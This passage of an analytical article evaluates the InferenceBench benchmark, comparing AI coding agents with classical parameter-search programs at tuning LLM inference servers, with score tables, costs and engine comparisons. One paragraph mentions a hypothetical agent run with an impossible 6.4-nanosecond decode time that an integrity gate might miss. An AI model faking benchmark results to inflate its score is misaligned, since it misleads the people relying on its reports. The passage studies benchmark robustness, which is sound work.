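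| D: all three | 6.10× | 3.01× | 0.61 | 1.96× | 0.37 |
| Mean | | | 0.77 | | 0.42 |

On this scale, matching the reference would be worth one point in every scenario. Under the current rule, going from 1× to the reference multiplies the aggregate by 3.1 in the throughput scenario but by 1.5 in prefill, so agents lose much more by failing throughput runs than prefill runs. The new scale would also give a slow but valid server zero, the same score as a broken one and never a lower one.

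However, a single failure would count for more. In the hypothetical scenario with two servers at 12× and one failure, the score would fall by exactly a third. The current rule reduces the loss by averaging the speedups first. Heavier penalties can make a benchmark less informative. The official SWE-fficiency score, for example, is a harmonic mean, so failed tasks dominate it. Dong and colleagues found that it could not distinguish any of seven models from the others, while their own score divided the same models into four groups.

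The maximum would also limit how much undetected cheating could raise a score. A decode time of 6.4 nanoseconds corresponds to a speedup of about 6.4 million×. If the integrity gate had missed such a run and the agent had otherwise matched Sonnet 4.6, the agent's aggregate would have risen from 8× to more than 160×. With a maximum of 3, its mean score would have risen only from 0.77 to about 0.94.

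The score's weak point is its reference. For throughput, the reference of 89× came from TGI, which may have generated shorter answers than the other engines. If the best vLLM search result (46.7×) were the reference instead, Sonnet 4.6's throughput score would rise from 0.79 to 0.92 with no change to its servers. Dong and colleagues recommend keeping the baseline and reference fixed and dated, and remeasuring both on the machine that runs the tests.

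The choice of scale may affect the distances between agents more than their order. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up whole programs, compared a logarithmic score, a capped logarithmic score and the share of running time saved. Almost all the resulting changes in rank were between agents within two percentage points of each other.

Dong and colleagues would report the cost of the agent's work next to its score, without combining them. *InferenceBench* already publishes these costs, which include GPU time. Over twelve runs, Sonnet 4.6 cost $251 and reached 8.08×, GLM-5 in OpenCode 1.14.19 cost $77 and reached 6.20×, and GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI cost $72 and reached 3.82×. Each of the other twelve agents scored lower and cost more than at least one of these three. Claude Opus 4.7 cost the most, at $1,645, and reached an aggregate of 2.25×.

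## Agents compared with simple parameter search

*InferenceBench* compared agents with three parameter-search programs, which had the same GPU and two-hour limit. In the April 2026 runs, the best agent reached an aggregate speedup of 8.08×, the best search program 11.53×, and vLLM with default settings 4.05×.

### How the programs choose a configuration

Each program repeatedly picks a configuration, launches the server, measures its speed and records the result. The three programs differ in how they use earlier results.

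Random search draws every setting at random from its permitted range. It works well when good configurations are common. If 5% of all configurations are good enough, the chance of finding at least one in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 79% for 30 tries and 95% for 60.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) sorts the configurations measured so far into a good group (the fastest fraction) and the rest. It then estimates how often a configuration like *x* occurs in the good group, *l*(*x*), and in the rest, *g*(*x*). The next configuration it tries is the candidate with the highest ratio *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). Suppose TPE has measured 20 servers and counts the fastest five as good. If four of those five used 8-bit weights, but only three of the other 15 did, the ratio for 8-bit weights is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The ratio for all other formats together is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so TPE will then mostly propose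 8-bit weights.

SMAC predicts the speed of untested configurations with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the results. It uses the average of the trees' predictions as its forecast and their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. SMAC picks the configuration with the highest expected improvement, which is the average of max(0, predicted speed − best speed so far). If the best server so far runs at 10× and every tree predicts exactly 10× for a candidate, the expected improvement is zero. SMAC would instead try a candidate for which half the trees predict 5× and half predict 13×, because its expected improvement is 1.5× even though its average prediction is only 9×.

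### What the programs could change

For vLLM, the search covered 11 settings:

- the maximum number of requests in a batch, and of tokens per step
- the share of GPU memory the engine may use, and the page size of the KV cache
- prefix caching, chunked prefill and CUDA graphs, each on or off
- the number formats of the weights and of the cache
- the attention backend
- the number of tokens that speculative decoding guesses at a time

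Separate searches covered ten settings of SGLang and nine of TGI. None of the search programs could switch engines, edit an engine's code or write a kernel, so they had far less freedom than the agents.

Each search had two hours per scenario. *InferenceBench* says that launching and evaluating one configuration takes minutes, so a search could try a few dozen. The search programs must have evaluated configurations with short tests, since a full pass of the decode workload takes more than two hours on default vLLM.

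The three methods may have given similar results because two or three settings, such as quantization and speculative decoding, account for most of the gain. A random draw would then get those settings right fairly often, and TPE and SMAC would have too few results to learn much about the others. *InferenceBench* instead suggests that two hours are enough to cover most of the search space. That is less likely, because 11 settings with only two values each make 2,048 combinations, far more than a few dozen tries can cover.

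### The April 2026 results

The table shows speedups over the PyTorch baseline with their standard errors. The search programs used only vLLM. Claude models ran in Claude Code 2.1.114, GPT models in Codex CLI 0.125.0, and Gemini and GLM in OpenCode 1.14.19. The last column shows the total API fees for each agent's 12 runs.

| Method | Aggregate | A: prefill | B: decode | C: throughput | D: all three | API fees |
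|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SMAC search** | 11.53 ± 0.68 | 4.37 ± 0.34 | 15.23 ± 1.27 | 46.7 ± 3.6 | 5.69 ± 0.42 | none |
| **TPE search** | 11.25 ± 0.74 | 4.48 ± 0.39 | 14.76 ± 1.45 | 43.5 ± 3.7 | 5.58 ± 0.51 | none |
| **Random search** | 10.20 ± 0.92 | 4.21 ± 0.47 | 11.34 ± 1.59 | 41.8 ± 5.1 | 5.42 ± 0.61 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08 ± 1.10 | 3.47 ± 0.48 | 12.03 ± 3.29 | 33.9 ± 4.2 | 3.01 ± 0.50 | $203 |
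| GLM-5 | 6.20 ± 1.48 | 3.44 ± 1.22 | 4.45 ± 1.73 | 26.4 ± 12.7 | 3.66 ± 0.05 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.16 ± 0.78 | 3.35 ± 0.07 | 4.81 ± 0.72 | 31.2 ± 4.4 | 2.87 ± 0.43 | $62 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (high) | 5.48 ± 0.51 | 3.54 ± 0.09 | 3.38 ± 1.32 | 29.0 ± 2.0 | 2.60 ± 0.01 | $79 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 5.08 ± 0.92 | 3.53 ± 0.05 | 2.24 ± 0.96 | 25.8 ± 0.7 | 3.25 ± 1.37 | $147 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (medium) | 4.86 ± 1.14 | 2.75 ± 0.87 | 3.73 ± 1.48 | 19.3 ± 9.3 | 2.82 ± 0.24 | $83 |
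| GPT-5.5 (high) | 4.22 ± 1.30 | 3.06 ± 1.07 | 2.59 ± 1.59 | 19.1 ± 9.1 | 2.08 ± 0.54 | $54 |
| **Default vLLM** | 4.05 ± 0.07 | 1.25 ± 0.04 | 2.25 ± 0.10 | 48.7 ± 1.7 | 1.96 ± 0.06 | none |
| **Default SGLang** | 3.92 ± 0.09 | 1.22 ± 0.05 | 1.77 ± 0.07 | 51.1 ± 2.3 | 2.14 ± 0.09 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.89 ± 1.17 | 1.00 | 2.77 ± 1.78 | 25.6 ± 9.9 | 3.21 ± 0.33 | $136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.82 ± 0.85 | 3.12 ± 1.11 | 1.00 | 32.6 ± 3.1 | 2.09 ± 0.54 | $24 |
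| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 3.54 ± 0.69 | 1.00 | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 15.0 ± 3.6 | 2.23 ± 0.20 | $228 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.37 ± 0.98 | 3.69 ± 0.43 | 1.00 | 18.0 ± 8.6 | 1.93 ± 0.47 | $124 |
| **Default TGI** | 3.30 ± 0.06 | 1.14 ± 0.04 | 1.37 ± 0.06 | 41.9 ± 1.5 | 1.80 ± 0.05 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.96 ± 1.02 | 2.67 ± 0.85 | 1.00 | 9.7 ± 8.7 | 2.97 ± 0.32 | $168 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25 ± 0.32 | 1.07 ± 0.06 | 1.00 | 19.0 ± 0.9 | 1.27 ± 0.27 | $1,597 |
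| GPT-5.2 Codex | 1.55 ± 0.27 | 3.07 ± 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.87 ± 0.44 | $31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.24 ± 0.19 | 0.77 ± 0.23 | 1.00 | 3.1 ± 1.7 | 1.00 | $34 |

Seven of the 15 agents scored higher than default vLLM on the aggregate, and eight scored lower. All three search programs beat every agent on the aggregate and in each scenario, except that Sonnet 4.6's average on decode was slightly higher than random search's.

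The strength of the evidence for SMAC's lead varies by scenario. On decode, its lead over the best agent is smaller than the standard error, because Sonnet 4.6's three runs differed widely. In the combined scenario, the lead is almost five standard errors. On the aggregate, SMAC leads Sonnet 4.6 by about 2.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. The comparison also slightly favors the agents, because the best of 15 averages is probably due in part to luck. SMAC clearly outperforms a typical agent, as the median aggregate was 3.89×.

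All 12 of Sonnet 4.6's servers passed both gates but were slower than the ones SMAC found, so its deficit was not due to failed runs.

### What the results cost

An agent's 12 runs used 24 hours of GPU time, which cost about $48 at the Runpod cloud rate of $1.99 per hour that *InferenceBench* uses. Twelve two-hour searches would cost the same and incur no API fees. Including API fees, a run by Sonnet 4.6 cost about $21 on average, compared with $4 for a search. Spending more on the model did not reliably produce better servers. The three agents with the highest API fees finished 13th, 10th and 1st.

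These sums hardly matter to a company that will use the server for a long time. Running one H100 for a year at the same price costs about $17,400, so a server with 10% more throughput saves about $1,600 a year. A $21 agent run that beat the search by even 1% would pay for itself. An engineer also has to write the search program and choose its settings, and a few hours of that work can cost more than all 12 of Sonnet 4.6's runs. In April, the search's speedups were a stronger argument for it than its lower cost.

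### Tuned and untuned vLLM on throughput

In Scenario C, the best search result for vLLM (46.70×) was lower than the result for untuned vLLM (48.69×). *InferenceBench* does not explain this. The difference is half its standard error, so chance could explain it if vLLM were the only case.

SGLang shows the same pattern far more strongly. Its default settings reached 51.12×, while the three searches of its settings ended between 31.95× and 33.05×, about five standard errors lower. A search that had measured the defaults under the same conditions would have kept them, so either the searches never tried the defaults or the project measured them under different conditions.

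The searches may well have missed the defaults, since randomly choosing values for about ten settings almost never produces that exact combination. But two other results suggest that the conditions also differed. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 started with a working, untuned vLLM server and finished at 27.41×, although agents in that test typically changed only one or two settings. If the untuned server really ran at 48.69×, such small changes would have almost halved its throughput. The default results are also above the roughly 42× that memory bandwidth permits for full-length answers with 16-bit weights.

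The most likely reason is that the default figures for Scenario C are too high compared with the others. The default servers may have generated shorter answers, or the agents may have installed other versions of the engine. If untuned vLLM runs at about 27×, SMAC's 46.70× would be a substantial gain, about what one would expect from 8-bit weights. This is a conjecture, but the project could test it by making the default configuration the first try of every search. The finding that every agent did worse on throughput than an untuned engine depends on the default figures, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison of agents with search, which does not use them.

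### Objections to the comparison

People chose which settings the search programs could vary, so the programs had human guidance on where to search. *InferenceBench* counters that all of these settings are documented command-line options, which an agent can list with a single command. The agents' prompt also names many of them, but not prefix caching or speculative decoding, which is one of the strongest techniques for fast decoding. The agents still knew about speculative decoding, since 84% of the transcripts mention speculation, but only the search was certain to try it.

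Hints about which optimizations to try can help an agent a lot. When *InferenceBench* removed the list of possible optimizations from the prompt, GPT-5.4's aggregate fell from 5.08× to 2.62×, while Claude Opus 4.7's barely changed (2.25× and 2.54×). *InferenceBench* did not test an agent given the same 11 settings and ranges as the parameter search, so part of the gap between the agents and the search may come from the engineers' choice of settings.

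The search programs also started with an installed engine, whereas agents had to install one and get it to run. This explains many of the agents' failures but not the whole gap, because agents that began with a ready-made vLLM server failed less often but still did worse than the search programs in every scenario.

Another objection is that each engine had its own two-hour search, and the main comparison uses the engine with the best aggregate. The choice of engine mattered little for the aggregate, as even the weakest combination, SMAC on SGLang, reached 8.97×, more than any agent. The objection does apply to the highest search figure that *InferenceBench* reports, 14.30×. That figure combines the best of nine searches in each scenario, chosen afterwards, so it represents 18 hours of searching per scenario. A similar selection among the 15 agents, taking the best average in each scenario,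 gives 8.62×.

An agent could also have run a search itself. It had a GPU, an evaluation script, internet access and two hours, and both TPE and SMAC are free software. *InferenceBench* mentions no agent that wrote a search program, and only about 2% of the runs launched three or more different non-default vLLM configurations, so at most a handful can have included anything like a systematic search. Agents could therefore have matched the search results with existing tools, and their shortfall reflects how they chose to spend their time.

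### Results since April

In June 2026, Yeon (2026) announced version 1.0.1 of the benchmark, which added ten entries, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and new scores for some older models. A few days later, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Claude Fable 5 (Low) first among 22 models, with 8.74×.

That is 0.66 above Sonnet 4.6's April result, which has a standard error of 1.10, so it is not clear evidence of progress. It is also 24% below SMAC's 11.53×, but this comparison is uncertain too. The project rescored some older agents, and Yeon's announcement mentions "select models" but not the search programs. If SMAC's figure dates from before the rescoring, the two numbers may not share a baseline or rules.

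Even with identical scoring, a newer agent has advantages over the April search. It can install a more recent engine than vLLM 0.11.0, which may be faster without any tuning. It can also read the published *InferenceBench* results online, including which engine did best in each scenario. A fair test would repeat the search with current engines.

An agent's score can also change greatly without a new model. When a few lines in the prompt told Claude Opus 4.7 to change one thing at a time and reserve the last 15 minutes for checks, its aggregate score rose from 2.25× to 8.61×, moving it from 13th place to above the April leader. Its April score evidently understated what it could do. Scaffolds also contain instructions, which may change between versions, so a leaderboard entry is hard to interpret without the prompt and the scaffold version.

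### The same contest in model training

In *InferenceBench*, agents tried very few configurations, so the results cannot show how good their proposals would have been over a long search. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave every method 24 hours of training time, with five minutes per try, so each made about 300 tries or more. They used autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which a language model repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and tests the result. The language model doing the search could not stop early or spend the time rechecking an old result.

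The small model had about 50 million parameters. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. To limit human influence on the choice of settings, a script collected all 14 named constants from the training code, including the model's depth, its batch sizes and several learning rates, though people still set the ranges. All methods started from Karpathy's configuration, which scored about 0.991, and any try that ran out of GPU memory was given a score of 100.

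The table shows each method's best score, averaged over three repetitions, with the standard deviation. Qwen3.5-27B is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and CMA-ES is another classical search method.

| Method | Best score | Tries that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
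| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

When Qwen3.5-27B could only choose values for the 14 settings, it barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. Its tries varied only about an eighth as much as those of random search, which is why it almost never ran out of memory. Giving a language model more tries is therefore not enough by itself if the model stays close to the first configuration that works.

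LLAMBO uses a language model to predict which configurations will do well. Ferreira and colleagues tested two versions, which ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their tries. This was about as often as random search, even though the model was given some or all of the earlier results. TPE and CMA-ES, which keep explicit statistics on past tries, learned to avoid configurations that were too large.

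Letting the language models edit the code freely helped them much more. Opus 4.6 practically tied with TPE, since the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 "still falls short". With Qwen3.5-27B, code editing was clearly weaker, and the classical methods reached a similar score about four times as fast. Those times favour the language models because they exclude the models' own computing time.

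Random search did much worse here than in *InferenceBench*, where it came close to SMAC. More than half of its tries ran out of memory, and the rest needed good values for several learning rates at once. Random search is therefore a stronger baseline on some tasks than on others.

The study is limited evidence about agents. Its language models had no tools and could not look anything up, and the researchers switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. It covers a single task, and its newest models date from early 2026.

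### Centaur, a hybrid of both

Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid called Centaur, in which CMA-ES and a language model share the search. CMA-ES describes the region it considers promising with a bell-shaped probability distribution and draws each new configuration from it:

*x* = μ + σ*z*, with *z* drawn from a normal distribution with covariance *C*

Here μ is the current centre of the search, σ is the step size, and *C* records which settings tend to improve the result when they change together. After each batch of results, CMA-ES moves the centre towards the better configurations and adjusts σ and *C*.

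In 30% of the tries, Centaur shows the language model these three quantities, along with the configuration that CMA-ES proposes, the five best configurations so far and the last 20 results. The language model may then replace the proposal, and Qwen3.5-27B did so every time. CMA-ES learns from the outcome either way. In one case, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the GPU, and also picked a more memory-efficient attention pattern. The new configuration got the best score of that run up to then.

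With Opus 4.6, Centaur reached 0.9739 ± 0.0012, the best average in the study and about two standard errors better than TPE. With a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 0.9766. Ferreira and colleagues say this small model is enough to beat all classical methods, but its lead over TPE is again only 0.0002.

It is less clear how the language model helps. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, it made 88 of the 275 tries and 6 of the 24 improvements. About 7% of its tries were improvements, compared with 10% of those by CMA-ES, so its suggestions were no better on average. They may have helped by reaching configurations that CMA-ES would not have tried. The standard deviation between repetitions fell from 0.0036 to 0.0005 when Qwen3.5-27B was added, which suggests that the language model mainly improved searches that had started badly.

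Centaur's scores eventually got worse as the language model's share of the tries grew. At 80%, Centaur scored 0.9849 with the small Qwen model and 0.9902 with the larger one, both worse than CMA-ES alone. The small model did best at 10%, scoring 0.9744. Each of these figures comes from only two repetitions.

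## Why the settings of a serving system depend on one another

A parameter search measures complete configurations, so it can find a good combination without an explanation of why it works. An agent that adjusts one setting at a time has a harder job, because the effect of most settings depends on the other settings, the traffic and the GPU.

### How much memory a request needs

Many of these dependencies run through the KV cache. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, and in each layer it stores a key and a value for eight attention heads, with 128 numbers in each. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

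32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

If 64 requests hold 2,048 tokens each, the most that Scenario C allows, the cache takes up 64 × 2,048 × 128 KiB = 16 GiB, or about 17 GB. An engine that may use 90% of an 80 GB H100 has 72 GB, of which the weights take 14.5 GB. The remaining 57.5 GB can hold the cache for about 214 such requests, or somewhat fewer in practice, because the engine also needs working memory.

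A smaller GPU runs out of memory much sooner. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) does the same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, which also needs 128 KiB per token, on an Nvidia L4 with 24 GB. The weights leave at most 8 GB, enough for 15 requests of 4,096 tokens. If all the prompts share their first 90% and the engine stores that part only once, 139 requests fit.

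How much other settings help depends on these numbers. Storing the weights at 8 bits frees about 7 GB on the H100, which makes room for 27 requests beyond the existing 214. On the L4 it frees about 8 GB, which doubles the space for the cache. The model matters too. Qwen2.5-7B needs only 56 KiB of cache per token because it has fewer layers and key-value heads.

*SLO-Guard* (2026), a program that tunes vLLM automatically, has rules for these dependencies. The limit on tokens per step must be at least as high as both the limit on simultaneous requests and the maximum request length. The cache must also have room for the maximum number of simultaneous requests at their maximum length. Such rules prevent crashes but can exclude good configurations. The longest requests in *InferenceBench* have 9,216 tokens, and 64 of them would need 77 GB, so the memory rule would forbid a limit of 64 requests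 on the H100. Yet that limit works in Scenario C, where requests are much shorter. The rule about maximum length apparently applies only when chunked prefill is off, because Anwar and Keshvadi ran vLLM with a maximum length of 16,384 tokens and a limit of 2,048 tokens per step.

### Raising the batch limit

Suppose an agent raises the number of requests that vLLM may process at once, while the client always keeps 64 requests in progress. Prompts and answers in Scenario C average about 920 tokens each. For these lengths, the memory-bandwidth formula for decode gives the following estimates, which exclude prefill time.

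| Batch limit | Time per token | Requests per second | Wait before a request starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.2 ms | 3.3 | 14 s |
| 32 | 6.1 ms | 5.7 | 6 s |
| 64 | 7.8 ms | 8.9 | none |
| 256 | 7.8 ms | 8.9 | none |

Raising the value from 16 to 64 makes TPOT 50% worse, because each step reads more cache, but it increases throughput 2.7-fold and almost eliminates the wait that dominates TTFT. An agent that looked only at TPOT would undo the change. Raising it from 64 to 256 has no effect, since the client never sends more than 64 requests at once. In Scenarios A and B, where requests come one at a time, none of these values makes a difference.

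With longer texts, the same change can make performance worse. The H100 in this example has cache space for only 47 requests of 9,216 tokens each, so a limit of 64 may fill the cache. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the engine then interrupts some requests, discards their stored results and recomputes them later. If this happens often, the guide recommends giving the engine more GPU memory or lowering the batch limits.

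The limit on tokens per step also interacts with the number of running requests. vLLM gives every running request its next token first and uses the rest of the limit for prefill. With a limit of 512 tokens, 64 running requests leave 448 for prefill, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens needs 19 steps. With 256 running requests, it needs 32 steps, and each step takes longer. vLLM's documentation recommends a low limit, such as 2,048, for steady decode, a higher one for short TTFT, and more than 8,192 for throughput, especially for small models on large GPUs.

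Larger batches also reduce the benefit of speculative decoding. When the server guesses four tokens ahead for a single request, each step processes five tokens. At 16 bits, the H100 can process about 295 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights, so checking the guesses adds almost no time. With 64 requests, the same setting requires processing 320 tokens per step, and wrong guesses begin to slow the server down.

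Code changes interact with settings in the same way. *A2Optimizer* (Lee, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) points out that batch settings determine the sizes of the matrices a kernel multiplies, and therefore how much a faster kernel helps. A new kernel can in turn move the bottleneck elsewhere and change which settings are best. The paper cites kernels that ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation but made the whole server at most 1.25 times as fast.

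### Differences hidden in the defaults

Anwar and Keshvadi show how easily one setting can distort a comparison of engines. They ran vLLM 0.6.3 and SGLang 0.4.1 on an L4 GPU with simulated traffic from groups of agents. With 8,192-token prompts that shared 90% of their tokens, vLLM's median time to first token was 64 times as long as SGLang's. In benchmarks, such gaps are usually attributed to SGLang's prefix cache, which can reuse a shared beginning of any length, whereas vLLM reuses only whole blocks of 16 tokens.

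But the engines also differed in whether they used chunked prefill. SGLang 0.4.1 turned it on because the GPU had less than 25 GB of memory. vLLM 0.6.3 left it off because the configured maximum length was below its threshold of 32,768 tokens. When Anwar and Keshvadi turned it on in vLLM as well, the difference in throughput shrank by 78% at the load where it had been largest. The differences in time to first token shrank by 30% to 67% on a logarithmic scale.

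At that load, the two engines' throughput then differed by only 4.6%, yet vLLM's median TTFT was still 12 times as long because of a growing queue. Suppose two requests arrive per second and a server completes 1.9. After ten minutes, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about half a minute. After 20 minutes, the wait is about a minute. A slightly faster server that completes 2.1 per second has almost no queue. When requests arrive about as fast as the server can complete them, TTFT depends on the length of the test as much as on the engine, and a small gain in throughput can greatly reduce TTFT.

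Chunked prefill doesn't always matter much. *Attention to Detail* (Zine, Coignion and colleagues, 2026) varied three vLLM options and found that chunked prefill had little effect under the engine's other defaults, while the attention code and prefix caching mattered more. The effects depended heavily on the model and the workload, and no configuration was best in every case. Current versions of vLLM always turn chunked prefill on, so an agent that adds the option changes nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 probably did this in one decode run, where requests came one at a time and chunking could hardly have helped anyway.

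### Throughput under concurrent load

In Scenario C, every agent's average was below both the doubtful figure for untuned vLLM and the results of all three searches of vLLM's settings. The best-seen score for this scenario was 37.2×, while the weakest search reached 41.8×, so the low averages were not just a result of agents finding good servers and then failing to keep them.

According to *InferenceBench*, the settings of a serving system depend on one another because scheduling, batch formation, cache memory and arrival patterns interact. No single change reliably raises throughput, so an agent that tests one change at a time gets misleading feedback and may keep a bad change or drop a good one.

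This is true of serving in general, but two of the four factors matter little in Scenario C, because the cache fits easily into memory and the arrival patterns differ mainly in how many requests run at once. Batch limits and the choice of engine still matter, as does the risk of testing at the wrong load.

*Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) compared vLLM 0.19.1 with TensorRT-LLM 1.2.1, both with default settings, on an Nvidia L40S GPU. It tested an 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over 12 combinations of prompt and answer length.

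| Requests in progress | Engine with higher throughput | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TensorRT-LLM | 35% |
| 5 | TensorRT-LLM | 13% |
| 10 | TensorRT-LLM | 10% |
| 50 | vLLM | 3% |
| 100 | vLLM | 19% |

Each combination was measured only once, so the 3% lead means little, but the overall trend is clear. An agent that chose its engine after testing it with a few requests would have picked the one that is slower under heavy traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore measure every proposed change at several levels of load. They note that a kernel tuned for small batches can be slower than the original on large ones.

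Tests can also mislead when their text differs from the workload. In the benchmark of Zhong and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 tried speculative decoding on random text, saw no benefit and left it out. Random text is hard to predict, so most guesses about upcoming tokens fail. Claude Opus 5.5 also saw no benefit at first, but then tested 60 real answers from the workload. On those, the server produced 2.09 to 2.34 tokens per step, and the agent adopted the technique. Zhong and colleagues later resumed Opus 5's run from the same point twice, once with feedback from real answers and once without. Only the agent with feedback took up speculative decoding again, and its server delivered 1.13 to 1.31 times as much value as the other.

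Agents in Scenario C could have avoided these errors without spending much time. A full pass of 768 requests takes about four minutes at the 3.4 requests per second that GPT-5.4's servers averaged. An agent had time for perhaps a dozen realistic tests in two hours, even with several minutes for each restart. Misleading feedback from short tests may explain individual mistakes, but the time needed for realistic tests does not explain why agents ran so few.

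### The best engine for each workload

*InferenceBench* runs three search methods (random search, SMAC and TPE) on each of three engines, and the results show how much the best engine depends on the workload. The table gives the range of speedups across the three methods.

| Engine | A: prefill | B: decode | C: throughput | D: all three | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | 4.9–5.1× | 9.3–11.9× | 32–33× | 4.2–4.8× | 9.0–9.6× |
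| vLLM | 4.2–4.5× | 11.3–15.2× | 42–47× | 5.4–5.7× | 10.2–11.5× |
| TGI | 3.9–4.0× | 4.2–4.3× | 77–89× | 6.0–6.1× | 9.4–9.7× |

SGLang was fastest for prefill with every search method, but it led vLLM by only about one standard error. vLLM was fastest for decode with SMAC and TPE, while SGLang was slightly faster with random search. TGI led on throughput by the largest margin in the table, about five standard errors with SMAC, but its lead in the combined scenario was within the margin of error.

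TGI's weak decode result may be partly due to the search, because the nine TGI settings did not include speculative decoding, which was available in the searches of the other two engines.

TGI did best in the two scenarios whose scores include throughput and worst in the two that time single requests. This would happen if TGI ended its answers early, since shorter answers raise throughput without making any token faster. However, untuned TGI had lower throughput than untuned vLLM, which is evidence against this explanation. TGI's scheduler may instead suit large batches once tuned. The 89× figure is an uncertain target for agents until someone counts the tokens in those answers.

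Agents rarely faced this choice because nearly all of them settled on vLLM. *InferenceBench* therefore ran GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort in Codex CLI 0.125.0, and told it to submit a server built on SGLang or TGI. The table also includes its runs with a ready-made vLLM server. The aggregates come from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Inference Optimization by AI Agents*.

| Engine for GPT-5.4 | A | B | C | D | Aggregate | Search on the same engine | Valid runs |
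|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 3.53× | 2.24× | 25.84× | 3.25× | 5.08× | – | 10 of 12 |
| vLLM, ready-made | 3.71× | 4.08× | 27.41× | 3.48× | 6.17× | 10.2–11.5× | 12 of 12 |
| SGLang | 4.62× | 6.84× | 29.76× | 3.71× | 7.69× | 9.0–9.6× | 11 of 12 |
| TGI | 3.74× | 3.96× | 61.38× | 5.24× | 8.31× | 9.4–9.7× | 10 of 12 |

With TGI, GPT-5.4's throughput rose from 25.84× to 61.38×, well above any engine's default. Its aggregate rose to 8.31×, slightly higher than the 8.08× of Sonnet 4.6, the April leader, and the only change to the prompt was that it named the engine. If the agent had used SGLang for Scenarios A and B and TGI for C and D, its aggregate would have been about 10.0×, close to that of random search on vLLM. But this combination was picked in hindsight, and an agent would first have to find out which engine suits each workload.

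*InferenceBench* stresses that a better engine does not close the gap between the agent and the search programs, though it does make the gap much smaller. GPT-5.4 was 40% to 46% below the search programs on vLLM, but 14% to 20% below on SGLang and 12% to 14% below on TGI. Most of the vLLM gap comes from decode, where the agent reached 4.08× and the searches reached 11.3× to 15.2×. Poor tuning therefore hurt this agent's results much more on vLLM than on the other engines. These results cover a single model with three runs per scenario, and the decode averages in particular have large errors.

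### Software that does not fit together

Some combinations of settings fail before an agent can measure anything. FlashInfer, one of the attention backends, compiles some of its GPU programs the first time a server needs them. In a prefill run, GPT-5.4 chose FlashInfer for its speed on long prompts. The server then spent a long time compiling, and the evaluation script ran into connection errors or timeouts. The agent worked out the cause and planned to move the compiled files into its working directory.

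The location of those files matters because the benchmark launches the final server in a fresh container. If that container lacks the compiled files, compilation starts again during scoring, and a server that was fast in the agent's own tests may be slow or unreachable. GPT-5.4 eventually gave up on FlashInfer. In another prefill run, it added a warm-up step to the launch script so that the server would finish this one-time work before the scored requests arrived.

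Claude Opus 4.6 recovered less well in a throughput run. It started with FlashInfer and, when launches were unstable, switched to attention code written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. It then tried FlashInfer again with 8-bit settings, and returned to Triton when accuracy or speed got worse. The agent made each switch in reaction to a crash, a timeout or a loss of accuracy, and never compared the two backends on the same requests. So after four attempts it still did not know which gave higher throughput.

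*InferenceBench* calls this a dependency spiral. The repairs were real engineering work, but they took time the agent could have spent on optimization. A search program loses less time when a launch fails, because it can record the failure and try the next configuration without diagnosing the cause.

Failed launches take up a lot of time even in a system built for this work. In a 24-hour run that Lee and colleagues describe, agents sent 17 changes to a server with eight H100s for testing. Eight of the changes brought too little gain, and three failed with startup or measurement errors. These 11 changes occupied the server for 11.3 hours. Testing one change at five levels of load took about 75 minutes, 45 of them spent starting and warming up the software. A 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU starts faster than GLM-5.3-Flash, the model used in that run, but an agent with only two hours still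 has time for few failed launches.

### Other models and another GPU

Lee and colleagues write that a change of model, hardware, workload or latency target means searching again for the best configuration. *InferenceBench* tested how well GPT-5.4 handles such changes by giving it two other models to serve and, separately, an A100, the predecessor of the H100. Each speedup is relative to the PyTorch server for the same model and GPU. The A100 aggregate is calculated from the four published averages.

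| Model and GPU | A | B | C | D | Aggregate | Valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, H100 | 3.5 ± 0.1 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 25.8 ± 0.7 | 3.3 ± 1.4 | 5.1 | 10 of 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, H100 | 41.6 ± 20.3 | 3.0 ± 2.0 | 44.4 ± 5.1 | 2.5 ± 0.8 | 10.8 | 9 of 12 |
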